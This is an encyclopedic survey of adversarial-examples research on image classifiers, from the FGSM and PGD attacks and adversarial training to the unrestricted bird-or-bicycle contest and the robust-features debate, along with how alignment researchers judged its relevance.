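# Adversarial examples research and its perceived relevance to AI alignment

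## How adversarial examples are made and how networks are trained against them

An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine-learning model make a mistake that a person would not. In the narrow, best-known sense, it is an ordinary input, usually a photograph, changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough that the model labels it as something else. Researchers have studied adversarial examples in neural networks since 2013, mostly for computer vision and security. People working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers or users intend, followed this research closely and disagreed about how much of it applied to alignment.

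An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a score for each possible label; the label with the highest score is its answer. The loss is a number that grows as the scores favour wrong labels, and training adjusts the network's internal weights until the loss is low on a large set of labelled images. The gradient is a list of rates, one for each number that could be adjusted, giving how fast the loss would rise if that number went up a little. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to raise it. Most of what follows refines this idea.

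A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, can change and wants. In the usual threat model for adversarial examples, the attacker knows everything about the network (a "white-box" attack), can change each pixel value by at most a small amount ε, and wants the network to give any wrong label. Researchers call this per-pixel limit an ℓ∞ bound. An ℓ2 bound instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change.

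The Alignment Newsletter carried much of the discussion among alignment researchers. Rohin Shah started it as a PhD student at Berkeley and published the first issue on 9 April 2018. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter*, described it as a weekly publication of recent content relevant to AI alignment. Entries summarise a paper or post and often add a signed opinion. By September 2019 the newsletter had eight active summarisers, according to *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), a notice from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Shah worked. It had over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry. Shah wrote most of the summaries on adversarial examples. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who joined in issue 27 to cover adversarial examples and robustness generally, wrote several of the others.

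### The first attacks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) treated the attack as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they sought the smallest change r, measured by ℓ2 length, that makes the network label x + r as l while keeping every pixel within its valid range of 0 to 1. Solving this exactly is impractical for a deep network, so they used a standard general-purpose optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss on label l, and searched over the weight.

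"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports finding adversarial examples for every image tested, in every network studied. In one test, alterations to a random handful of pictures made AlexNet, a well-known network for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories), label each of them "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in a normal image file.

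Random noise is much less effective than adversarial changes at fooling a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to 0%. Adversarial inputs lie in very particular directions from the original images, so ordinary testing will almost never find them.

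The second finding was that the examples transfer, meaning that images built to fool one network sometimes fool another. In a strict test of this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Images built against the first network gave the second an error rate of only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the same changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The networks therefore share some weak spots, and an attacker who cannot see a network may be able to train a substitute and use images built against it to fool the original.

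### One step along the gradient

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are so irregular. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, that they arise because the networks are too close to linear.

The argument starts with a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If each of the n inputs changes by ε, and the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. No single input changes by more than ε, however many inputs there are.

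In a linear model with 10,000 inputs and weights of size 0.1, changing one input by 0.01 moves the score by only 0.001. Changing every input by 0.01, with each sign chosen to push the score the same way, moves it by 10. If the score is turned into a probability with a logistic function, as is usual, a move from −5 to +5 takes the model from under 1% confidence to over 99%. If the signs are random instead, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is √10,000 × 0.001, or about 0.1, which is a hundred times smaller. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so the gap between noise and attack widens as images get larger.

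A deep network is not a weighted sum, but one can treat it as one in the neighbourhood of a given image, with the gradient in place of the weights. That gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the network's weights, y the correct label, and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. The method is exact for linear classifiers. On one that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, a visible change that still lets people read the digits easily. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

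The attack clearly works, but it is less clear whether linearity is the reason. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) supports the idea by proving that a single gradient step produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks, though with random weights rather than trained ones. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides evidence against it, finding in experiments that trained networks are more non-linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The two results may be compatible, since a function can rise steadily along a path with many small kinks, but the simple claim that an image and its attacked version sit on one linear piece of the function is wrong. A later account, in which the attack exploits real but fragile patterns in the data, has more to do with what networks learn.

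Because FGSM takes little computation, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate attacks during training and train the network on them. They weighted the loss on the clean image and the loss on its attacked version equally, recomputing the attack as the network changed. The error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error at 86% or above, as expected from the arithmetic.

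The catch is that they measured success with the same one-step attack they had trained against.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started instead from a statement of what a robust network would be. Let S be the set of permitted changes, for instance all those that move no pixel by more than ε. Then the goal is to find weights θ that solve

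min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L is the loss and E is the average over images x with labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the permitted change that does most damage to this image. The outer minimum is the trainer's: choose weights for which even the worst change does little. If the resulting loss is close to zero, no permitted attack succeeds, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

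Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which applies FGSM in many small steps and makes a correction after each. They trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8 on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. The training went as follows.

1. Take a training image and shift every pixel value by a random amount within the limit. A value of 100 may start anywhere from 92 to 108; say it starts at 105.
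2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. The value goes to 107.
3. Project: bring back to the boundary any value that has left the permitted range. If the next step takes the value to 109, it returns to 108.
4. Repeat until there have been seven steps.
5. Update the network's weights, in the ordinary way, to lower the loss on the attacked image with its *correct* label. Then go on to the next batch, and attack each image afresh when it comes round again.

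To test whether seven steps of gradient ascent come close to finding the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The attack ended at many different points, but the losses it reached were nearly the same, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients. They acknowledged that isolated, much worse points might exist which gradient methods rarely find. The support for the weight update is also experimental. A theorem in optimisation justifies training on the worst-case input when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds here, so the evidence that the method works is that the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

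PGD's multiple steps matter for training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with single-step FGSM at large ε, the networks learned to handle only the narrow kind of change FGSM makes and had no resistance to PGD.

On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 on a 0–1 scale, their network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they ran on it, 100 steps with 20 restarts. An ordinary network for the same task scored 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under plain FGSM. CIFAR-10 was much harder:

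| CIFAR-10 network and test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean images | 95.2% |
| Adversarial training, clean images | 87.3% |
| Adversarial training, FGSM | 56.1% |
| Adversarial training, PGD with 7 steps | 50.0% |
| Adversarial training, PGD with 20 steps | 45.8% |

Robust accuracy, the share of images the network gets right under a stated attack, was 45.8% at ε = 8/255, and clean accuracy fell by about eight points. Mądry and colleagues called this CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". Running seven attack steps before each weight update also takes roughly eight times as many passes through the network as ordinary training. The network also has to be large. In the MNIST experiments, very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same digit for every image.

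### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences appeared at the same time, often with better results and less computation. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested the nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence made the gradient useless to an attacker but did not remove the adversarial examples.

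A defence may clean up each image with a filter before classifying it. If the filter includes a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding, PGD fails because it has no useful gradient, and the defence looks strong. But the filter's output must be close to its input for the classifier to work, so the attacker can run the filter normally in the forward pass and treat its output as equal to its input when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. Some defences added randomness instead, and Athalye and colleagues attacked those by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Other defences passed the image through a long optimisation loop that made the gradient vanish or explode, so they rewrote the problem in variables that avoided the loop.

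Four of the seven defences fell to 0% accuracy, two fell to 5% and 9%, and the seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55%. These results are for the defences without any adversarial training that their designers had combined them with. Each attack stayed within the threat model that the defence's designers had chosen.

The failure is partly due to poor testing. Athalye and colleagues listed signs that should have raised suspicion, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, or an attack with no size limit that still fails on some images. An attack with no size limit can replace the image with anything, so if it doesn't succeed, the attack itself is flawed. They also pointed out that the mistake is easy to make because a single successful attack breaks a defence, so establishing that a defence works means showing that no attack succeeds. Seeing a few standard attacks fail is therefore weak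 evidence for a defence.

Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues designed it withstood attack about as well as they had reported. Athalye and colleagues reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 47% and found no sign of obfuscated gradients. The remaining defence, a variant trained partly on adversarial examples generated against another network, kept 15% accuracy under a smaller perturbation limit ε.

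Hendrycks reviewed the paper by Mądry and colleagues in issue 27 of the newsletter, in October 2018. He called it "a solid contribution" because it had survived analysis by outsiders, but thought it limited because the gains held only for ℓ∞ changes and only on small images. Mądry and colleagues had reported that their MNIST network also resisted fairly large ℓ2 changes, but Hendrycks pointed to follow-up work that disputed this. In the same issue he wrote about a new MNIST defence that had excited his peers, and advised waiting for third parties to reimplement it, which was sound advice about any defence after the ICLR re-test.

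Researchers overcame the limit to small images first. In issue 49, Hendrycks reported real robustness on ImageNet, achieved mainly through plain adversarial training at a large scale. He added that universities lacked the hardware to do the same.

### Where the numbers stand in 2026

Robust accuracy has since improved, though slowly and by much the same method. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. The best CIFAR-10 model reaches 75.28% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 and 93.6% accuracy on clean images. The best ImageNet model reaches 62.12% robust accuracy at half the permitted change, 4/255, and 78.80% on clean images. These figures would not include a better model that nobody had submitted. In November 2026, however, *Adversarial robustness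 does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used high-performing robust ImageNet models in an experiment, and the strongest scored 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images, practically the same as the leaderboard's best.

The CIFAR-10 record, set in 2024, uses a method from *MeanSparse* (2024) that is added to a network after adversarial training. Wherever an internal signal is close to its average value, the method replaces it with that average, which blocks small disturbances. This also removes the gradient that many attacks rely on, which is a reason for some caution about the result, although AutoAttack includes an attack that does not use gradients. The gain was small, since Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, had already reached 74% using adversarial training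 with a carefully planned compute budget.

They also measured how robustness grows with model size, data and the quality of synthetic training images, and extrapolated to a plateau near 90%. Reaching it by scaling alone would take an impractical amount of compute. They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. From a small sample, they estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because some changes within the 8/255 limit alter an image so much that it no longer matches its label. A perfect score on CIFAR-10 is therefore not a sensible target, and the remaining gap is perhaps 15 points rather than 25.

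Robust models are also still less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinarily trained network of the same or the closest standard design and found that the robust models were, on average, 8.5 percentage points less accurate. The average gap to the best ordinary ImageNet model of any design was nearly 18 points, but that comparison is harsher because the best models also had far more training data. On CIFAR-10, the leading robust model trails the best ordinary one by 5.9 points.

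Even in its narrowest form, with tiny changes, a known limit and a fixed list of labels, the problem remains unsolved after more than a decade. The best listed model for CIFAR-10 gets a quarter of the test images wrong under attack, and the best for ImageNet gets nearly two in five wrong. A good score also doesn't mean that a network classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people about half the time, but this reveals little because exactly one classifier in each disagreeing pair must match the person's choice. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that weren't involved in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3%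 of the time.

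## Dropping the rule that changes must be small

Nearly all of this work held the attacker to one rule: start from an ordinary image and change it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for real attackers who would have to obey that rule and found none. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

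| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that would not arouse suspicion | Walking past guards and a face-recognition camera in disguise |
| Any input that carries a required payload | Email spam, malware |
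| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with odd cropping or a thick border, so the uploader can make visible changes to the video. A spammer makes an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Subtlety often helps an attacker, but if a subtle change fails, the attacker can try a cruder one or start from a different picture.

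The usual example in papers on defences was a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that knocking the sign over is easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, and that a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They also objected to using ℓp norms to measure how small a change is. Shifting a whole image by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it counts as a large change under any of these norms.

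In the simplest attack Gilmer and colleagues describe, the attacker submits unmodified test images until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this easier because it tends to lower accuracy on unmodified images. They concluded that people should assume a defence makes a system less secure if it raises the error rate on these images.

Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with that part in the paper itself. He thought the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. FGSM reaches only a tiny set of images, but on an undefended model it finds an error almost every time. He wanted designers to weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy according to how often they expect attacks. In one comparison, a defended model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and used the attack the model was tested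 on. This seems the better way to decide, but it requires an estimate of the threat. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work under the small-change rule that had modelled the threat to a real system.

They also attacked the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, then the best available, by changing only background pixels well away from the strokes of the digit. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, after a median of six tries. Both attacks exceed the limit the network was trained for, so the earlier robustness figures are still valid, but they cover very little of what an attacker could do.

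### Whether robustness carries over

The small-change rule has a practical advantage, because a picture with only a tiny change keeps its old label and nobody needs to ask a person what it shows. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems.

Hendrycks took a similar view in *Alignment Newsletter #28* (Shah, 2018). He called the paper by Gilmer and colleagues his favourite of the year, because it countered press coverage and laboratory publicity that treated adversarial examples as "doom". The one case he could think of where invisibility might matter was people altering their own Facebook photos to defeat face detection. Otherwise, he thought much of the research was tackling "a simplified subproblem before moving to a more realistic setting".

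That defence of the toy problem depends on its solutions carrying over, and Hendrycks helped test whether they do. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues trained each network on 100 ImageNet classes against one kind of distortion, then tested the networks with 32 attacks of five kinds. Three kinds limited the change in pixel values under different norms, one altered the picture's JPEG-compressed form, and one, called elastic, warped the picture. Training against strong warping generally improved accuracy on strongly warped images but reduced it against every other kind of attack.

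A follow-up by the same group, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), scored networks on six attacks they had not trained against, including simulated fog and snow placed to cause the most errors. A score of 100 means a network does as well against an attack as the best networks trained on that attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Average score, six unseen attacks |
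|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues concluded that existing defences give "little robustness to unforeseen attacks". That is a bit harsh, since moderate ℓ∞ training tripled the score on unseen attacks and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. The third row is more worrying, because training against larger ℓ∞ changes improved the score on the standard test but worsened protection against everything else. A researcher who looked only at the standard test would have chosen the wrong network. Even the best network scored only about half the maximum.

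Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, reimbursed $2,351 of the researchers' technology costs for this work under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no limit on how much attackers could change an input. An unrestricted adversarial example is any input that people label with confidence and the model gets wrong, however the attacker made it. Goodfellow was again a co-author, as was Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. The other four worked with Goodfellow at Google Brain, and two of them announced the contest that September.

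The task was to tell birds from bicycles. People can do this reliably for any picture, and ordinary networks can get a perfect score on normal test photographs. The rules, which were still a draft, worked like this:

1. A defender submits a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. To qualify, it may abstain on at most 20% of a private set of clean photographs and must get the rest right. It must also withstand every adversarial image that attackers have already submitted.
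2. The organisers publish the model with its code and weights, so that attackers can aim at that model in particular.
3. Every few weeks a review board chooses the most promising defences and offers a small prize for breaking each one.
4. Attackers send in any image they like. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, suggested photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of generative models.
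5. Several people label the image. If they all agree that it is obviously a bird and the model answers "bicycle", or the reverse, the defence has failed. One such image is enough. The organisers throw out anything ambiguous, such as a bird riding a bicycle.
6. The first defence to survive 90 days wins half the prize pool. The other half is for attackers.

The right to abstain makes the problem easier but not trivial. The rules allowed a model to abstain whenever an image looked tampered with, but a model that abstained on everything would fail the first step. A model could in principle recognise the qualifying photographs and abstain on all others, but those photographs were private and the organisers reserved the right to run more tests.

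Before the contest proper, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. The spatial attack searched over rotations and shifts of the picture. SPSA made small ℓ∞ changes, using an estimate of the gradient that it got by querying the model at nearby points. The boundary attack started from an image that the model already got wrong and moved it towards the original, to end with a small ℓ2 change. The project's scoreboard also had a column for common corruptions such as blur, which involve no attacker. Its figures are accuracies at 80% coverage, where coverage is the share of images that a model answers:

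| Defence | Clean | Common corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline trained on the task's own extra images, October 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Baseline trained on ImageNet, September 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 (Zhang and Li), January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (Qin and Uesato), December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

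Both baselines came from Google Brain and had no specific defence. They did well on clean photographs but failed under the two attacks on pixel values. The other two entries used variants of adversarial training and took 15 months from the announcement to reach a perfect score against attacks that everyone knew in advance. Brown and colleagues had warned that many defences would work against those attacks but fail against others, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the last entry would have done against an attacker who could send any image.

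The main contest appears never to have opened, so no defence faced the 90 days and nobody won the main prize. In their last update, the organisers said they were checking the entry by Qin and Uesato and preparing to launch. Good First Issue, a directory of open-source projects, dates the last change to the code to 17 September 2020. A later contest, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), did take place, but its aim was to find stronger attacks, so it didn't settle whether any defence could survive them.

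### Why proofs do not help, and an attack that shows it

Shah liked the format, writing in issue 24 of the newsletter that it seemed to be "actually answering the question we care about, for a simple task". If he were building a defence, he would first gather a lot of training data from varied sources, then shrink the model in the hope that it would generalise better, and only then turn to published defences. The baseline results partly support the first step. The network trained on ImageNet, a far more varied collection, did much better on rotations and corruptions but no better against the pixel attacks.

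Shah doubted that formal verification would be much use. Verification means proving mathematically that no input in some set can fool the model, which requires defining the set exactly. This can be done for the images within ε of a given image, but not for the images that people would all call a bird, because, as he put it, one cannot include the human evaluators in the specification.

An attack published a few months earlier shows how large the gap is. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, trained an image generator that takes a label and a list of random numbers and produces a new picture with that label. To attack a classifier, they fixed the label, say 3, and started from a random list z⁰. They then adjusted the list z by gradient descent to minimise

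L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

where the λs are weights. L₀ is low when the classifier under attack gives the picture the wrong label. L₁ penalises moving z too far from z⁰, which stops every search from ending at the same picture. L₂ is low when a second classifier, trained along with the generator, still sees a 3. Because the attack starts with no original image, nothing guarantees the true label, so five crowd workers labelled each picture and the majority decided.

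One of the MNIST classifiers that Song and colleagues attacked had a proof that, on 94.2% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could fool it. The attack succeeded with 88.8% of its pictures against this classifier, and with 85.2% against the adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, where the best published small-change attack had succeeded 10.4% of the time. Song and colleagues noted that this does not break the proof, which concerns a different threat model. The result shows that a classifier can have a valid proof for nearly every test digit and still misread thousands of new ones.

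The results would not transfer directly to the contest. A majority of five is a weaker standard than unanimity, and people could tell the generated digits from real ones about 77% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The pictures also showed only digits and faces, which were easier to generate in 2018 than birds. The pictures that Reznik and colleagues used to split robust classifiers in 2026 suggest that generators have improved a great deal since then.

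### A research problem or a threat

In 2019 Catherine Olsson, who had announced the contest with Brown, suggested that alignment researchers think about this dispute by separating the case for adversarial examples as an unsolved research problem from the case for them as a real-world threat model. She thought machine-learning experts usually knew that an argument for one does not support the other, but that journalists and policy people often missed this. She saw a similar confusion when researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means to be a rational agent, tried to explain why their work was important.

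On this reading, Gilmer and colleagues refuted the usual security argument for studying small perturbations but not the value of studying them as a research problem. They said so themselves, and suggested presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning. Nicholas Carlini, another of the contest's designers, has argued for both kinds of work. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he said that a well-known picture of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole is no real threat but points to something fundamental about machine-learning models. In slides from 2021, he urged researchers to attack real systems, such as content filters and ad blockers, using realistic threat models.

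A commenter on Olsson's post was not sure that researchers observe the distinction. The commenter said that many papers studied imperceptible changes, or introduced new kinds of adversarial example, without explaining why or pointing to a research problem. The commenter suggested that the researchers may have seen it as a research problem but written their papers differently because they thought reviewers required it. Another reader asked how small perturbations connected to any deeper problem, beyond vague claims about machine learning's flaws. The survey by Gilmer and colleagues gives these doubts some support. They counted well over fifty recent papers that used the small-change rule, and found that papers defending it on security grounds only occasionally mentioned a real-world example and almost never discussed one at length.

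## What adversarial examples show about what networks learn

Adversarial examples can matter to alignment even if no attacker ever uses one, because they are evidence about what a network has learned. If a classifier gets 95% of test photographs right but fails on slightly altered copies, it has learned some rule other than the one people meant, and the ordinary test did not reveal it. *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, a LessWrong post, argues that in both adversarial robustness and alignment, people try to convey to a machine a function that exists only in their heads, and what the machine learns matches that function very well on average but fails badly in rare cases.

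If a network has learned patterns that appear in its training data only by chance, cleaner training may remove them. But if it has learned patterns that do predict the right answer and that people don't use, a higher test score may just mean that it relies on them more heavily.

### Patterns that predict well and break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks learn real patterns which people don't use. Take two classes, with y = +1 for one and y = −1 for the other. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if, for some ρ > 0,

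E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

and robustly useful if, for some γ > 0,

E[ min over δ ∈ Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

where Δ(x) is the set of changes an attacker may make to the image x. A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test. Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.3. If the attacker can lower it by at most 0.1, the feature still points to the right label on average. If the attacker can lower it by 0.5, the average drops to −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong one.

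Ilyas and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which the points in each class form a bell-shaped cloud. To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose measurement A averages +1 for birds and −1 for bicycles, with a standard deviation of 1, and an independent measurement B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best classifier weights each measurement by its mean for birds divided by its variance, which gives 1 for A and 40 for B, and classifies about 99% of inputs correctly. An attacker who can move the input a distance of 0.2 puts nearly all of that change into B, which reduces accuracy to 9%.

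Ilyas and colleagues proved that training against such attacks makes the classifier behave as if the data were noisier than they are. Adding 0.1 to both variances, for instance, brings the two weights to about 0.9 and 1.0. Accuracy under attacks of the same size rises to 79%, but clean accuracy falls to 87% because the classifier has given up most of the information in B. B was the better clue, so a classifier trained only for accuracy should use it.

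Their first experiment on real images removed the non-robust features from the data without changing the training method. They adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network and used it to build a new training set. For a photograph of a frog, they took an unrelated training image, adjusted it over 1,000 steps until it produced the same response in the robust network's last internal layer as the frog photograph did, and labelled the result "frog". Any pattern that the robust network ignores would come from the unrelated image, so it should carry no information about the label. They then trained a fresh network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on normal photographs. As a control, they repeated the process using an ordinary network to build the images.

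| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The third network was not trained on adversarial examples, but it is still somewhat robust to them, though far less than an adversarially trained network. So a network's vulnerability depends at least partly on its training data.

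The second experiment did the opposite and made only the non-robust features point to the right answer. Ilyas and colleagues took a picture of a cat, changed it slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a deer, and labelled it "deer". They did this to every training image, always using the next class on the list as the target, so every label in the new set looks wrong to a person. A network trained on this set still classified 43.7% of normal test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When they picked the target classes at random instead, accuracy rose to 63.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 64.4% with next-class targets and 87.9% with random ones.

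The fixed shift is the stricter test because everything a person can see in those images trains the network to call cats deer. A network that learned only that would score close to zero on normal photographs. This one scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the tiny changes, which can only help if the same patterns occur in real photographs of deer. It gave the shifted label to 16.2% of test photographs, so the patterns people can't see influenced it more than the ones they can. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the changes, the result reversed, with 5.8% for the true labels and 65.5% for the shifted ones.

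This account also explains why attacks transfer, since separate networks trained on similar data will find similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Attacks made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

A 2021 test of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to any text label, fits the same account. Stanislav Fort altered a cat picture so that CLIP labelled it "dog", then changed the available labels to "kitty" and "hound". CLIP labelled it "hound", so the attack had shifted CLIP's representation of the picture towards dogs in general, not just towards the label "dog".

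People may have some ability to see these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did well above chance on most images. But choosing among offered labels is much easier than noticing a pattern unprompted, and nobody in the experiment had to use such patterns to recognise anything.

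### Bugs as well as features

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of them, Preetum Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh, were sceptical at first but reproduced the relabelling result. Shah devoted the highlights of issue 62 of the Alignment Newsletter to the exchange and wrote of the main claim, "I buy this hypothesis."

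In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that other adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. He trained ten extra networks for the same task and built attacks that fooled the target network while the other ten still gave the correct label. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, these attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on the target but only 0.8% of the time on a newly trained network, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for standard PGD attacks. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his own attacks, the new network got 2.5% of normal photographs right and gave the shifted label to 75.9%, because it had learned only what a person would see.

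Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to learn. Every image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule for this task withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained one network until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 was then enough to alter its answer on nearly every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

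The original team (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant that all adversarial examples are features. They had claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because the useful but fragile patterns would remain. They added that Nakkiran's attacks support their account of transfer, since the attacks from which networks learned nothing also didn't transfer.

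Shah said he was more confident in the paper than its authors were. The black-and-white network had overfitted, because when a tenth of the labels are wrong, a network can score above 90% only by memorizing some of the wrong ones. He expected such bugs to become rarer with large, varied datasets, but he expected the mismatch between the network's features and human ones to persist. That is plausible for the toy task but less clear for the first construction, which worked on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with no added label noise.

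Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, looked for a flaw in the relabelling experiment. A small change towards "deer" might add a faint trace of something people recognise as deer-like. He found that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy when the new labels were random. He found no evidence of this with the fixed shift, where the visible content points to the wrong label and a small change can't reverse that.

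Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, saw the results as a case of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. Networks can even learn from unaltered images whose labels are all another network's mistakes. Shah agreed with the description but didn't think it weakened the original paper, arguing that networks can learn from these labels because the mistakes reflect the features used by the network that made them.

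Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks objected to the narrow focus on tiny perturbations. They wrote that networks rely on many kinds of superficial correlations and that tiny perturbations expose only some of them. They cited a network that correctly classified about 50% of ImageNet using only the finest detail, in images that look plain grey to people. They added that adversarial training had reduced accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3% in one test.

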